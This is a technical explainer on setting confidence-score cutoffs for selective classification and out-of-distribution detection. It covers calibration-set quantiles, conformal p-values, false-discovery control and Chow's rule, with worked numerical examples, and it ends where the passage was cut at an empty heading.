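# Setting abstention cutoffs on confidence scores without examples of novel inputs

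## Confidence scores, cutoffs and the errors they trade

Selective classification lets a machine-learning model decline to answer. For each input x, the system computes a confidence score s(x), which is higher when the model is more confident, and compares it with a cutoff τ, also called a threshold. The system answers if s(x) is at least τ and otherwise abstains, which usually means passing the input to a person or a slower model. Language models can work this way too, but image classifiers are the simplest example because it is easy to tell which of their answers are right.

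For a 2019 challenge run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, entrants trained classifiers on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions covering eight diagnoses, including melanoma. The test set held 8,238 images. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that 2,047 of these belonged to an "unknown" category with no training examples. Entrants knew the test set would include this category, as *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data* describes. A classifier that can output only the eight diagnoses gets all 2,047 wrong unless it abstains.

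Someone has to set the cutoff τ before the system goes into use, without having seen the novel inputs it should catch, meaning inputs from outside the source of the training data. Stand-ins may be hard to get, and Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, add that they may not resemble the actual novel input, which is often an "unknown unknown". Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, describe the same problem from the user's side, where an installed detector receives novel data from a source that nobody fitted it on.

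The developer does have in-distribution data, drawn from the same source as the training data, and usually enough to set some aside. The n examples held out form the calibration set. The developer runs the finished model on them, records the scores, and computes τ from the result. Using training examples instead would make the cutoff too high, since networks tend to be more confident on examples they have already fitted. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier on 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept 1,000 others only for choosing cutoffs.

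Using calibration examples to predict error rates on future inputs assumes that the two are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. If the next input is exchangeable with nine calibration examples and no scores tie, it has exactly a one-in-ten chance of scoring lowest. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. A novel input is not exchangeable with the calibration examples, because it comes from a different source. Ordinary inputs also stop being exchangeable with the calibration set when conditions change, so a cutoff's error rate can drift from the intended one after launch.

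### Three scores from the same logits

A classifier with K classes produces K raw numbers, z₁ to z_K, called logits, and picks the class with the largest. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Three common confidence scores are computed from the logits. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the largest softmax probability. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the largest logit. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy, which is lower for familiar inputs. Flipping its sign gives the logarithm of the summed exponentials (log-sum-exp), which is higher for familiar inputs. All three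 scores were still in common use when *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) surveyed the options.

For the logits (4, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and they sum to 58.3. The other two columns show the effect of changing the logits.

| Score | Formula | (4, 1, 0) | (7, 4, 3) | (4, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | exp(max z) / Σ exp(z_k) | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.495 |
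| Maximum logit | max z | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Energy score | log Σ exp(z_k) | 4.07 | 7.07 | 4.70 |

The middle example adds 3 to every logit. This multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change, but the other two scores rise by 3. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) treats this shift as an extra degree of freedom in the logits, which changes log-sum-exp without affecting the ordinary training loss. Two models could therefore predict the same probabilities for every input and still need maximum-logit cutoffs that differ by 3. A cutoff applies only to one score on one model, and a retrained model needs a new one.

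In the last column, two classes tie, and the softmax score falls by nearly half even though no logit went down. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues were concerned with this case. A classifier with a thousand classes often spreads its probability over several similar ones, and a low softmax score then means that the exact class is hard to determine, not that the picture is unfamiliar. A softmax cutoff of 0.9 rejects this input, but no maximum-logit cutoff can distinguish it from the input in the first column.

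A softmax score is not a reliable probability without calibration, so setting τ = 0.9 does not guarantee at most one error in ten. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave its wrong answers an average of 80%. Softmax scores can also bunch together near 1. Liu and colleagues show a network that gives a CIFAR-10 image a softmax score of 1.0 and an image from SVHN, a collection of house numbers, a score of 0.99. The energy scores for the same images were 11.19 and 7.11. This is one pair, chosen to make the point, but it shows how narrow the gap between familiar and novel inputs may be for a softmax cutoff.

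### Four error rates

In a hypothetical example, a system with a fixed confidence cutoff τ receives 1,200 inputs, 200 of them from classes absent from the training data.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, classifier right | 905 | 15 | 920 |
| In-distribution, classifier wrong | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Novel | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 1,030 | 170 | 1,200 |

The false-rejection rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the system rejects, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Its target value is α. The miss rate is the share of novel inputs that the system accepts, here 80 of 200, or 40%. The acceptance rate, which many papers call coverage, is the share of all inputs that get an answer, here 1,030 of 1,200, or about 86%.

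Selective risk is the error rate among accepted inputs, and its target is r*. The rate depends on which inputs are counted. Among accepted in-distribution inputs, it is 45 of 950, or 4.7%. Including the 80 accepted novel inputs, all of which are errors, raises it to 125 of 1,030, or 12.1%. A developer working from a calibration set sees only the smaller figure. If the cutoff is so high that no inputs are accepted, selective risk is undefined, and Gogulapati never records it as zero.

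As τ rises, the false-rejection rate rises or stays the same, while the miss rate and acceptance rate fall or stay the same. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs, usually falls too, but it rises if the classifier was right about the newly rejected inputs.

Papers report the same quantities under conflicting names because some treat familiar inputs as the "positive" class and others treat novel inputs as positive. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found both conventions in wide use and some papers that never specify one.

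| Quantity | If in-distribution is positive | If novel is positive |
|---|---|---|
| False-rejection rate | 1 − true-positive rate | false-positive rate |
| Miss rate | false-positive rate | 1 − true-positive rate |
| "False-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate" | miss rate when α = 5% | false-rejection rate when the miss rate is 5% |

The last row causes trouble because papers differ on which inputs count as positive. Liu and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positive, so their figure is a miss rate at a cutoff that can be set with in-distribution data alone. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses the same convention but reports the complement. Its ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had a "true negative rate" of 14.0% on photographs of scenes, which is a miss rate of 86.0%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a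 benchmark for reinforcement-learning systems, counts anomalies as positive. It sets its threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies and then reports how many clean inputs it flags. Setting that threshold requires examples of anomalies, so the figure describes a cutoff that is unavailable before deployment.

Two other conventions define positives by whether the prediction is correct, regardless of whether the input is novel. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) counts correct predictions as positive, while *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) counts incorrect ones. Their rates are calculated from the rows for right and wrong answers, so relabelling cannot turn them into miss rates.

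### What the cutoff is supposed to catch

Those last two papers differ from the rest because they use abstention for a different purpose. Jaeger and colleagues sort the possible failures using an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears. If the input is a meerkat, neither label is right. If it is an ape of a breed missing from the training data, there is a right label, which the classifier may or may not find. The classifier will also sometimes mislabel an ordinary ape.

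The meerkat is a novel class, so the miss rate matters most. Novel classes are also the hardest case for the three scores, which measure doubt about *which* label applies and only indirectly whether any label does. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat–dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier labels it confidently. If it scores higher than most real cats, any cutoff high enough to reject it also rejects most of the cats.

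The unfamiliar breed is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer to each stays the same. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and then shown paintings of cats. The miss rate is a poor measure here, because accepting a painting and correctly calling it a cat is a success. It is better to measure selective risk on the shifted inputs, along with the share of them that the system still answers. Jaeger and colleagues add that deciding how much a picture must change to count as an outlier is largely a matter of opinion, unlike deciding whether its label is wrong.

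For ordinary mistakes, the relevant rate is selective risk on in-distribution data, which can be estimated directly from a labelled calibration set. The false-rejection rate would be misleading here because it counts useful abstentions as errors. In the table of counts, the classifier was wrong on 35 of the 50 "false" rejections, so abstaining on those inputs was useful. *TrustLoRA* (2025) distinguishes two tasks: out-of-distribution detection rejects only unknown classes and accepts mistakes on known ones, while failure detection is meant to reject both. Dang and colleagues choose failure detection and extend it to adversarial attacks, which are inputs deliberately altered to force an error.

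The best confidence score depends on whether the aim is to detect novel inputs or to reduce selective risk. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show that the ideal score for separating novel from in-distribution inputs is the ratio of the two input densities, which does not depend on whether the classifier is right. The ideal score for reducing selective risk is the expected error at each input. A single cutoff on a single score can serve both aims only to the extent that these two scores rank inputs in the same order.

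### Why AUROC does not supply a cutoff

Papers on novelty detection mostly compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of novel inputs accepted as the cutoff τ varies over its whole range. The area under it equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random novel one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who introduced the measure to this field, liked it partly because it "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection". That is reasonable for comparing scores, but a deployed system uses a single point on the curve, its operating point, which someone has to choose.

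A developer cannot use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to choose a cutoff, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Lee and Kang note that adding a constant to every score leaves AUROC unchanged. The equivalent cutoff, however, moves by that constant. Computing AUROC also requires a sample of novel inputs, which the developer lacks.

Nor does a given AUROC imply a given error rate once the cutoff is in place. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated three detectors with identical areas:

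| Simulated detector | AUROC | Miss rate at 5% false rejection | False-rejection rate at 5% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.68% | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| B | 84.68% | 80.1% | 46.3% |
| C | 84.68% | 53.7% | 62.6% |

Detector B is the worst of the three when a developer fixes the false-rejection rate, but it would be the best if the developer could somehow fix the miss rate. The ranking of real scores also depends on the measure. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on house numbers, the softmax score had a higher AUROC than the energy score (91.9% against 91.0%), but at 5% false rejection it missed 48% of the house numbers, compared with 36% for energy.

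Dang and colleagues point out that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but doesn't guarantee that it is easy to find. Benchmark results tend to obscure this limitation because they use a separate threshold for each novel dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues instead tested ODIN, a detector based on an adjusted softmax score, with a single cutoff set at the conventional point where 95% of in-distribution images pass. It missed 4.3% of the novel images from a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection, 11.4% of those showing scenes and 50.9% of those showing house numbers. The AUROC on house numbers was still 89.9%, and a cutoff tailored to them would have brought both error rates to 18.5%, but finding that cutoff required the house-number images themselves.

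## Placing the cutoff at a quantile of in-distribution scores

A developer with no novel images can't tailor a cutoff to them, but can still decide how many familiar inputs to give up. That takes only a calibration set and a target false-rejection rate α:

1. Freeze the model and the confidence score.
2. Run the model on n held-out in-distribution examples and record the scores. The examples need no labels.
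3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Multiply α by n + 1 and drop any fraction. Call the result ℓ.
5. Set τ to the ℓ-th lowest score. The system abstains on every later input that scores below τ.

With 1,000 examples and α = 5%, the product is 50.05, so ℓ is 50 and the cutoff is the fiftieth-lowest score.

Some papers leave out the n + 1. *DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the plain empirical quantile, which is the lowest score with at least a fraction α of the scores at or below it. For 1,000 examples, the two rules pick the same score. For 50 examples, the plain quantile is the third-lowest score, while the n + 1 rule picks the second-lowest. A new in-distribution input falls below the third-lowest score 3 times in 51, or 5.9% of the time, which is above the target. It falls below the second-lowest 3.9% of the time.

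### How 95% became the default

The usual choice is α = 5%, so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced ODIN, used this number to compare detectors. One of its four measures was the miss rate when 95% of in-distribution images pass. Different detectors' scores have different scales, so comparing miss rates requires a common reference point, such as 95%. The measure does not account for the consequences of rejecting an input. The study also used novel inputs, holding out 1,000 images from each novel dataset to tune the score's two parameters.

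Liu and colleagues also report miss rates at 95%. For deployment, they say only to choose the threshold on in-distribution data so that "a high fraction" passes. Geng and colleagues later included the α-quantile in the definition of the detector and again reported results at 95%. A developer who copies both the definition and the number is deploying with a cutoff that the papers used for reporting results.

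The same 5% also means something different in a benchmark than in a deployed system. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) compares detectors using thresholds based on the false-rejection rate measured on the test set, so the reported rate matches the target by construction. A deployed system's cutoff is set without the inputs it will later receive, so its rate only comes near the target.

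Some papers choose a different number. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) built a detector for text generators such as translation systems and set its threshold so that at least 80% of in-distribution data pass. They argue that even carefully assembled datasets may contain many outliers, which a stricter filter should remove. But a translation service with α = 20% refuses up to one in five ordinary sentences, which is tolerable only if the fallback adds little delay or expense.

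The choice between 80% and 95% is a practical judgment that statistics can't settle. In the skin-lesion challenge, 6,191 test images belonged to the eight known diagnoses, so α = 5% would send about 310 of them to a dermatologist. Whether that is too many depends on the dermatologist's time and the harm from a wrong answer.

### Training scores and tied scores

The examples have to be held out because confidence scores are higher on training examples than on fresh ones. Suppose the fifth percentile is 0.90 on training examples and 0.70 on fresh ones. A cutoff of 0.90 then rejects the intended 5% of fresh inputs plus everything between 0.70 and 0.90. The developer needs held-out data to measure and correct for this gap, and could use that data to set the cutoff instead. Papers are not always careful about this. Darrin and colleagues set their threshold on the training set, while Geng and colleagues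 define theirs over training inputs in one place but use validation data in the algorithm.

The error is worst for scores that compare an input with stored training examples. One version of RAINPROOF measures the distance from the model's output on a new input to the nearest output in a reference set. Every reference example is at distance zero from itself, so a cutoff computed from those same examples would be zero, and the system would reject nearly everything. Reehorst and Schniter therefore require a validation set that is independent of any data used to design the score.

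Softmax scores cause a separate problem because they saturate near 1, where rounding can produce exact ties. Single-precision arithmetic has no numbers between 0.99999994 and 1, so in a two-class model a logit lead of 18 gives a score of exactly 1. Half-precision formats produce ties at much smaller leads.

Tied scores cause a problem only when the cutoff equals the tied value. Suppose 960 of 1,000 calibration scores equal 1 and the other 40 are lower. The fiftieth-lowest score is then 1, and a system that abstains *below* 1 rejects about 4% of familiar inputs. The detectors in Liang et al., Liu et al. and Geng et al. all reject scores *at or below* the threshold, so a threshold of 1 would reject every input. No cutoff in this example rejects exactly 5% of familiar inputs. The developer can break ties at random or switch to a score that doesn't saturate, such as the energy or the maximum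 logit.

### Conformal p-values and the rank argument

The promise behind the quantile rule comes from conformal inference, a family of methods that turn the scores of any model into statistical guarantees. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, treat abstention as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the new input comes from the same source as the calibration set, and its conformal p-value is

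p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≤ s(x)) / (n + 1).

A score below all 1,000 calibration scores has a p-value of 1/1,001, and a score above all of them has a p-value of 1. Rejecting inputs with p(x) ≤ α is the same as applying the cutoff τ. The p-value is at most α when at most ℓ − 1 calibration scores are at or below s(x), which happens exactly when s(x) is below the ℓ-th lowest calibration score.

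Counting is enough to prove that this rejects, on average, at most a fraction α of in-distribution inputs. Adding the new score to the n calibration scores gives n + 1 scores. For each score, the fraction of the n + 1 scores that are no higher than it, including itself, is the p-value it would have if it were the new one.

At most ℓ of the n + 1 scores can have a count of ℓ or less. The highest score with such a count has a count that includes all the others in this group as well as itself, so the group can't have more than ℓ members. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, it is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 places, so its chance of being in the group is at most ℓ/(n + 1). This is at most α because ℓ was rounded down.

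The argument holds even if the score is useless for detecting novel inputs. A random number generator would satisfy it while rejecting 5% of familiar inputs and 5% of novel ones. The argument also holds when scores are tied because, as Bates and colleagues point out, ties only make the p-values conservative, so the system rejects somewhat fewer familiar inputs than α allows. Without ties, the average rejection rate for familiar inputs is exactly ℓ/(n + 1).

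With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a target of α = 5% requires at least 19 examples. With 18, even an input that scores below all of them has a p-value of 1/19, or 5.3%, and the system never abstains. A target of 1% requires at least 99 examples, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999.

These minimums refer to exchangeable examples, which may be far fewer than the recorded scores. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) calibrates a novelty threshold for a robot arm that predicts the results of its own actions. Each step of a movement depends on the earlier ones, so the steps are not exchangeable. The paper summarises each trajectory by a quantile of its uncertainties and calibrates on these summaries. A thousand steps from ten trajectories then count as ten examples.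 Ten photographs of one patient's mole would raise the same problem.

A p-value of 0.03 means that about 3% of in-distribution inputs have scores this low. It doesn't mean that the input has a 97% chance of being novel, because that chance also depends on how common novel inputs are and how they score. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) notes that a large p-value isn't evidence that an input is in-distribution either.

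### The true rate for one calibration set

The guarantee so far holds only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. In practice, the developer draws one and keeps using it. If an unlucky draw puts the cutoff too high, the system keeps rejecting too many familiar inputs. Bates and colleagues compare this to many researchers each buying a dataset. The method works on average across them, but that may not console a researcher whose data were unrepresentative.

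The true false-rejection rate varies with the calibration sample. It equals the cutoff's percentile, meaning the share of all in-distribution inputs that score below the cutoff. If the scores are continuous and the examples are independent draws, the percentiles of the n calibration scores are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The cutoff's percentile is the ℓ-th smallest of these, so the false-rejection rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, whatever the model or choice of score. Bates and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Vladimir Vovk. The distribution has mean ℓ/(n + 1) and variance ℓ(n + 1 − ℓ) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

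For α = 5%, the formula gives the following:

| Calibration examples n | Rank of cutoff ℓ | Mean false-rejection rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 5.00% | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 4.95% | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.00% | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.00% | 0.2 points |

Nineteen examples meet the minimum but give a very unreliable cutoff. There is a 13.5% chance that the true rate is above 10%, twice the target. With 100 examples, the chance that it is above 8% is about 9%. With 1,000, the rate will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%, which is probably good enough for most purposes.

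The relative spread is roughly one divided by the square root of nα, where nα is about the number of calibration scores in the rejected tail. Stricter targets therefore need more data. A 1% target needs 5,000 examples to match the relative precision of a 5% target with 1,000. Even with 1,600 examples, a developer aiming for 1% has about a 3% chance of a true rejection rate above 1.5%.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the distribution on real images. The SVHN collection of house numbers includes an extra set of about 530,000 images, which they divided into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they chose a cutoff at α = 10% and measured the false-rejection rate on the more than 520,000 remaining images. The theory predicts a Beta(1,000, 9,001) distribution, with a mean of 10% and a standard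 deviation of 0.3 points. The Beta distribution they fitted to the 53 measured rates had nearly the same parameters. Because the calibration and test images came from a single collection, the experiment confirms the size of the sampling error when exchangeability is a reasonable assumption, but it doesn't test how often that assumption holds after launch.

### A bound for the calibration set in hand

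A developer who needs a guarantee on more than the average false-rejection rate can lower the cutoff so that the rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The rate has a known Beta distribution for each rank, so the developer can choose the highest rank whose distribution has at least 1 − δ of its mass at or below α.

Reehorst and Schniter find the cutoff's rank by bisection. For n = 1,000, α = 5% and δ = 10%, the search starts halfway, at rank 500. In 90% of draws, the true rate there is below about 52%. That bound is far above the 5% target, so the search moves down to rank 250, where the bound is 27%. It keeps halving the interval until two neighbouring ranks remain. The bound is just over 5% at rank 42 and 4.9% at rank 41, so the cutoff is the 41st-lowest score instead of the 50th.

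The correction lowers the average false-rejection rate from 5.0% to 4.1%, but the lower cutoff also accepts more novel inputs. Without the correction, the true rate exceeds 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets, though usually not by much. The correction has a much larger effect when the calibration set is small. With 100 examples, the cutoff drops from the fifth-lowest score to the second-lowest, and the average rate falls to 2.0%. With 10,000, the cutoff drops only from rank 500 to rank 472. With fewer than 45 examples, no calibration score is low enough to give the guarantee at these settings.

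This calculation assumes that the developer fixed α beforehand. A developer who picks a cutoff after comparing the rejection rates of many needs a bound that holds for all cutoffs at once. Bates and colleagues provide several such bounds, each of which replaces the conformal p-value with a larger one. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, their version based on the generalized Simes inequality raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The developer can then compare the adjusted p-value with any α.

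A stronger extra guarantee requires a lower cutoff. At α = 5%, the Simes version puts the cutoff at the 33rd-lowest score, compared with the 41st-lowest for a bound at one fixed α. A better-known bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, adds about 0.039 to every p-value, which lowers the cutoff to the 11th-lowest score. Bates and colleagues prefer bounds that are tight for small p-values, because rejections depend on those. They also built a version by simulation, which takes a few seconds to compute for 10,000 calibration examples.

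### Many inputs at once

Fixing the false-rejection rate does not fix the share of rejections that are false alarms. Suppose a system screens 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel, with a cutoff at α = 5%. It will reject about 495 familiar inputs. Even if it also rejects all 100 novel ones, about 83% of its rejections will be false alarms. For a bank whose staff investigate every flagged payment, that share may matter more than α.

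The false discovery rate is the expected share of in-distribution inputs among the rejected ones, with the share counted as zero when nothing is rejected. The standard way to control this rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works on a whole batch. For a target rate q, it sorts the batch's m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most qk/m, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

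A p-value cutoff of t rejects at most about mt familiar inputs. If it rejects k inputs in total, mt/k is a cautious estimate of the share that are false alarms, and the procedure takes the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate within q. A batch with many low-scoring inputs therefore gets a higher p-value cutoff than one with few, so the system has to collect the whole batch before it can decide about any input.

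The usual proof requires p-values that are independent or that depend on each other only in certain ways. Conformal p-values are not independent because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores are unusually high, every p-value in the batch is lower than it should be. Bates and colleagues prove that this is a form of positive dependence that the proof allows, and that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below (1 − π)q, where π is the share of novel inputs in the batch. The bound again holds on average over calibration sets. They also show that the guarantee holds under John Storey's refinement, which estimates 1 − π from the number of large p-values and uses the estimate to reject more inputs.

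Batches need larger calibration sets than single decisions. In the example with 10,000 inputs, take q = 10% and n = 1,000. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is within the procedure's threshold only when k is at least 100, so the procedure rejects either nothing or at least 100 inputs. With 10,000 calibration examples, the minimum number of rejections above zero falls to 10.

Bates and colleagues tested the method on seven standard collections of anomalies, including fraudulent card payments. They used an isolation forest, a common anomaly detector, and at most 2,000 calibration examples. A tenth of each test batch was novel, and the target was q = 20%. They repeated the experiment with many calibration sets to see how the results varied. "Corrected" results use the p-values adjusted by simulation, with δ = 10%.

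| Data | Average false discovery rate | 90th percentile across calibration sets | Novel inputs caught | 90th percentile, corrected | Novel inputs caught, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% | 19.8% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| ALOI | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average false discovery rates are close to the target or below it, as the theorem says, but on the digits data a tenth of the calibration sets give rates above 26.6%. The correction prevents this, but how many detections it removes depends heavily on the data. It removes very few on Shuttle, where novel inputs are easy to distinguish, and more than three-quarters on the digits. On ALOI the method satisfies its guarantee while detecting almost no novel inputs, which is possible because the false discovery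 rate is measured only over the inputs that the system rejects.

Fisher's method can produce too many false alarms when the p-values share a calibration set. It tests whether a batch contains *any* novel input by adding up the logarithms of the p-values and comparing the sum with a threshold that assumes independence. The shared set can shift the p-values in the same direction, and these small errors add up in a large batch. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% and a batch three times the size of the calibration set, Bates and colleagues calculate a true rate of 20.5% for large samples. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 71.7%. They derive a corrected threshold that brings the average rate back to 5%.

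### Several scores for one input

Multiple testing also arises with a single input when a developer uses more than one confidence score. If the system computes 12 independent scores and abstains whenever any of them is in its lowest 5%, it abstains on 46% of familiar inputs. Adding the scores and testing the sum avoids this, but can miss a novel input. Magesh and colleagues give the example of two scores with the same bell-shaped distribution for familiar inputs. If a new kind of input raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the distribution of the sum stays the same, so a test on the sum can't detect the change.

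Magesh and colleagues compute a conformal p-value for each score and apply a Benjamini-Hochberg-style test to the set. With two scores, the basic version rejects the input if the smaller p-value is at most α/2 or the larger is at most α. If the input is familiar, every rejection is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of a false rejection. But the scores all come from one input and may depend on each other in any way, so the positive-dependence result of Bates and colleagues doesn't apply. Magesh and colleagues therefore adjust the thresholds and obtain a bound on false rejections that holds for the particular calibration set.

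Reehorst and Schniter use an approach that seems simpler. They combine up to 24 scores into one number, then calibrate it like any other confidence score. The combined calibration scores already reflect any dependence among the individual scores, so the rank argument applies without a correction for it. The combining rule then affects only how well the detector separates novel inputs from familiar ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, their own rule had an average AUROC of 96.8% over four novel datasets. Fisher's rule and Stouffer's, which adds up the scores after converting each to a standard bell curve, both averaged 96.7%, while a rule equivalent to Benjamini–Hochberg averaged 95.6%. Fisher's rule is safe here because its output is calibrated rather than compared with a textbook value.

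Geng and colleagues combine p-values from seven networks and estimate how many of the networks classify the input as familiar. They acknowledge that this estimate may cause more false rejections, and they rely on experiments to show that the false rejection rate stays near its target. Calibrating the final decision on fresh in-distribution data would guarantee this.

### Batches with known structure

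So far, the same cutoff has applied to every input in a batch. Sometimes the developer knows that novel inputs cluster, as when network attacks come at certain hours, and wants to flag inputs more readily at those times. Lowering the p-values for those hours breaks the guarantee, because an ordinary input is no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples once its p-value has been lowered.

*Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) solves this by pairing each test input with an in-distribution example from a "mirror set", which is as large as the batch and separate from the calibration set. The method computes a conformal p-value for each member of the pair and divides both by the same weight, which is larger where novel inputs seem more likely. If the test input is familiar, its weighted p-value is as likely to be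 above the mirror example's as below it.

This symmetry provides an estimate of the false alarms. For a given cutoff t on the weighted values, the method counts the pairs in which the partner is lower than the test input and no higher than t. Familiar test inputs should be the lower one in about as many pairs. Adding one to this count and dividing by the number of pairs in which the *test input* is the lower one and no higher than t gives an estimate of the false discovery rate. The method takes the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below q, and rejects the test inputs that are lower than their partners and no higher than t. The weights may come from the batch itself, provided that swapping a test input with its partner would leave them unchanged. Sun and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate then stays at or below q for any sample size. Because of the added one, the method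 rejects either nothing or at least 20 inputs when q = 5%.

They tried the method on recorded network traffic with 1,000 attacks hidden among 8,000 to 26,000 ordinary connections, using the hour of the day to set the weights. Attacks were concentrated in a few hours, and none occurred at 9 a.m. or 5 p.m. At q = 5%, the method found more attacks than a comparable one that ignored the hour, and its advantage was greatest when attacks were rarest. But the mirror set uses a lot of data. In the largest test, it took 27,000 of the 30,000 available in-distribution examples, leaving 1,500 each for training and calibration.

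The theorem allows the frequency of attacks to vary by hour, but it assumes that ordinary traffic is exchangeable across hours. If a nightly backup makes normal connections look odd at 2 a.m., those connections will get lower values than partners from the afternoon far more than half the time. The partner will then have the lower value in too few pairs, so the method will underestimate its false alarms. To avoid this, the developer would have to draw each connection's partner from the same hour.

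## Choosing the cutoff to bound the error rate among accepted answers

If the calibration examples are labeled, the developer can choose a cutoff that keeps selective risk, the error rate among accepted in-distribution inputs, at or below a target r*. A quantile cutoff ignores whether the accepted answers are right, because the developer computes it without labels.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's rule, published in 1970, puts a price on each outcome. Let a wrong answer cost M, an abstention cost A, and a right answer cost nothing. If the top class has probability p of being right, answering costs (1 − p)M on average, so abstaining is cheaper when

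p < 1 − A/M.

Papers usually set M, the cost of a mistake, to 1, which makes the cutoff 1 minus the cost of abstaining. If a wrong diagnosis costs $1,000 and a referral to a dermatologist costs $50, the cutoff is 0.95. At $200 per referral, it falls to 0.8. In a two-class problem the top probability is never below 0.5, so if abstaining costs at least half as much as a mistake, the system should always answer.

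Whether a classifier abstains depends only on which side of the cutoff its confidence falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an abstention cost of 0.2, where p = 0.88 and p = 0.96 lead to the same decision. The probabilities therefore need to be accurate only near the cutoff.

Softmax scores are often poorly calibrated. On 1,000 held-out images, the CIFAR-10 classifier that Gogulapati trained had an average top probability of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%. Someone who trusted these probabilities would expect only a quarter of the mistakes that occur, and would abstain too rarely. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They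 proposed a separate cutoff for each class, which improved the results on remote-sensing images.

The costs of errors and abstentions can be as hard to obtain as the probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of putting a cost on a self-driving car handing control back to its driver. It may be easier to specify an acceptable error rate among accepted inputs, called a target selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best rule for such a target has the same form as Chow's, which accepts an input when its own chance of error is below some limit.

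That limit is generally higher than r*, because low-risk inputs offset riskier ones in the average. Suppose a third of inputs have a 1% chance of error, a third have 8% and a third have 30%. With r* = 5%, the system can accept all of the first two groups, which gives a selective risk of 4.5%. It can also accept a random 4% of the last group, which raises the risk to 5%. Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.05 would accept only the first group.

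### An upper bound from counted errors

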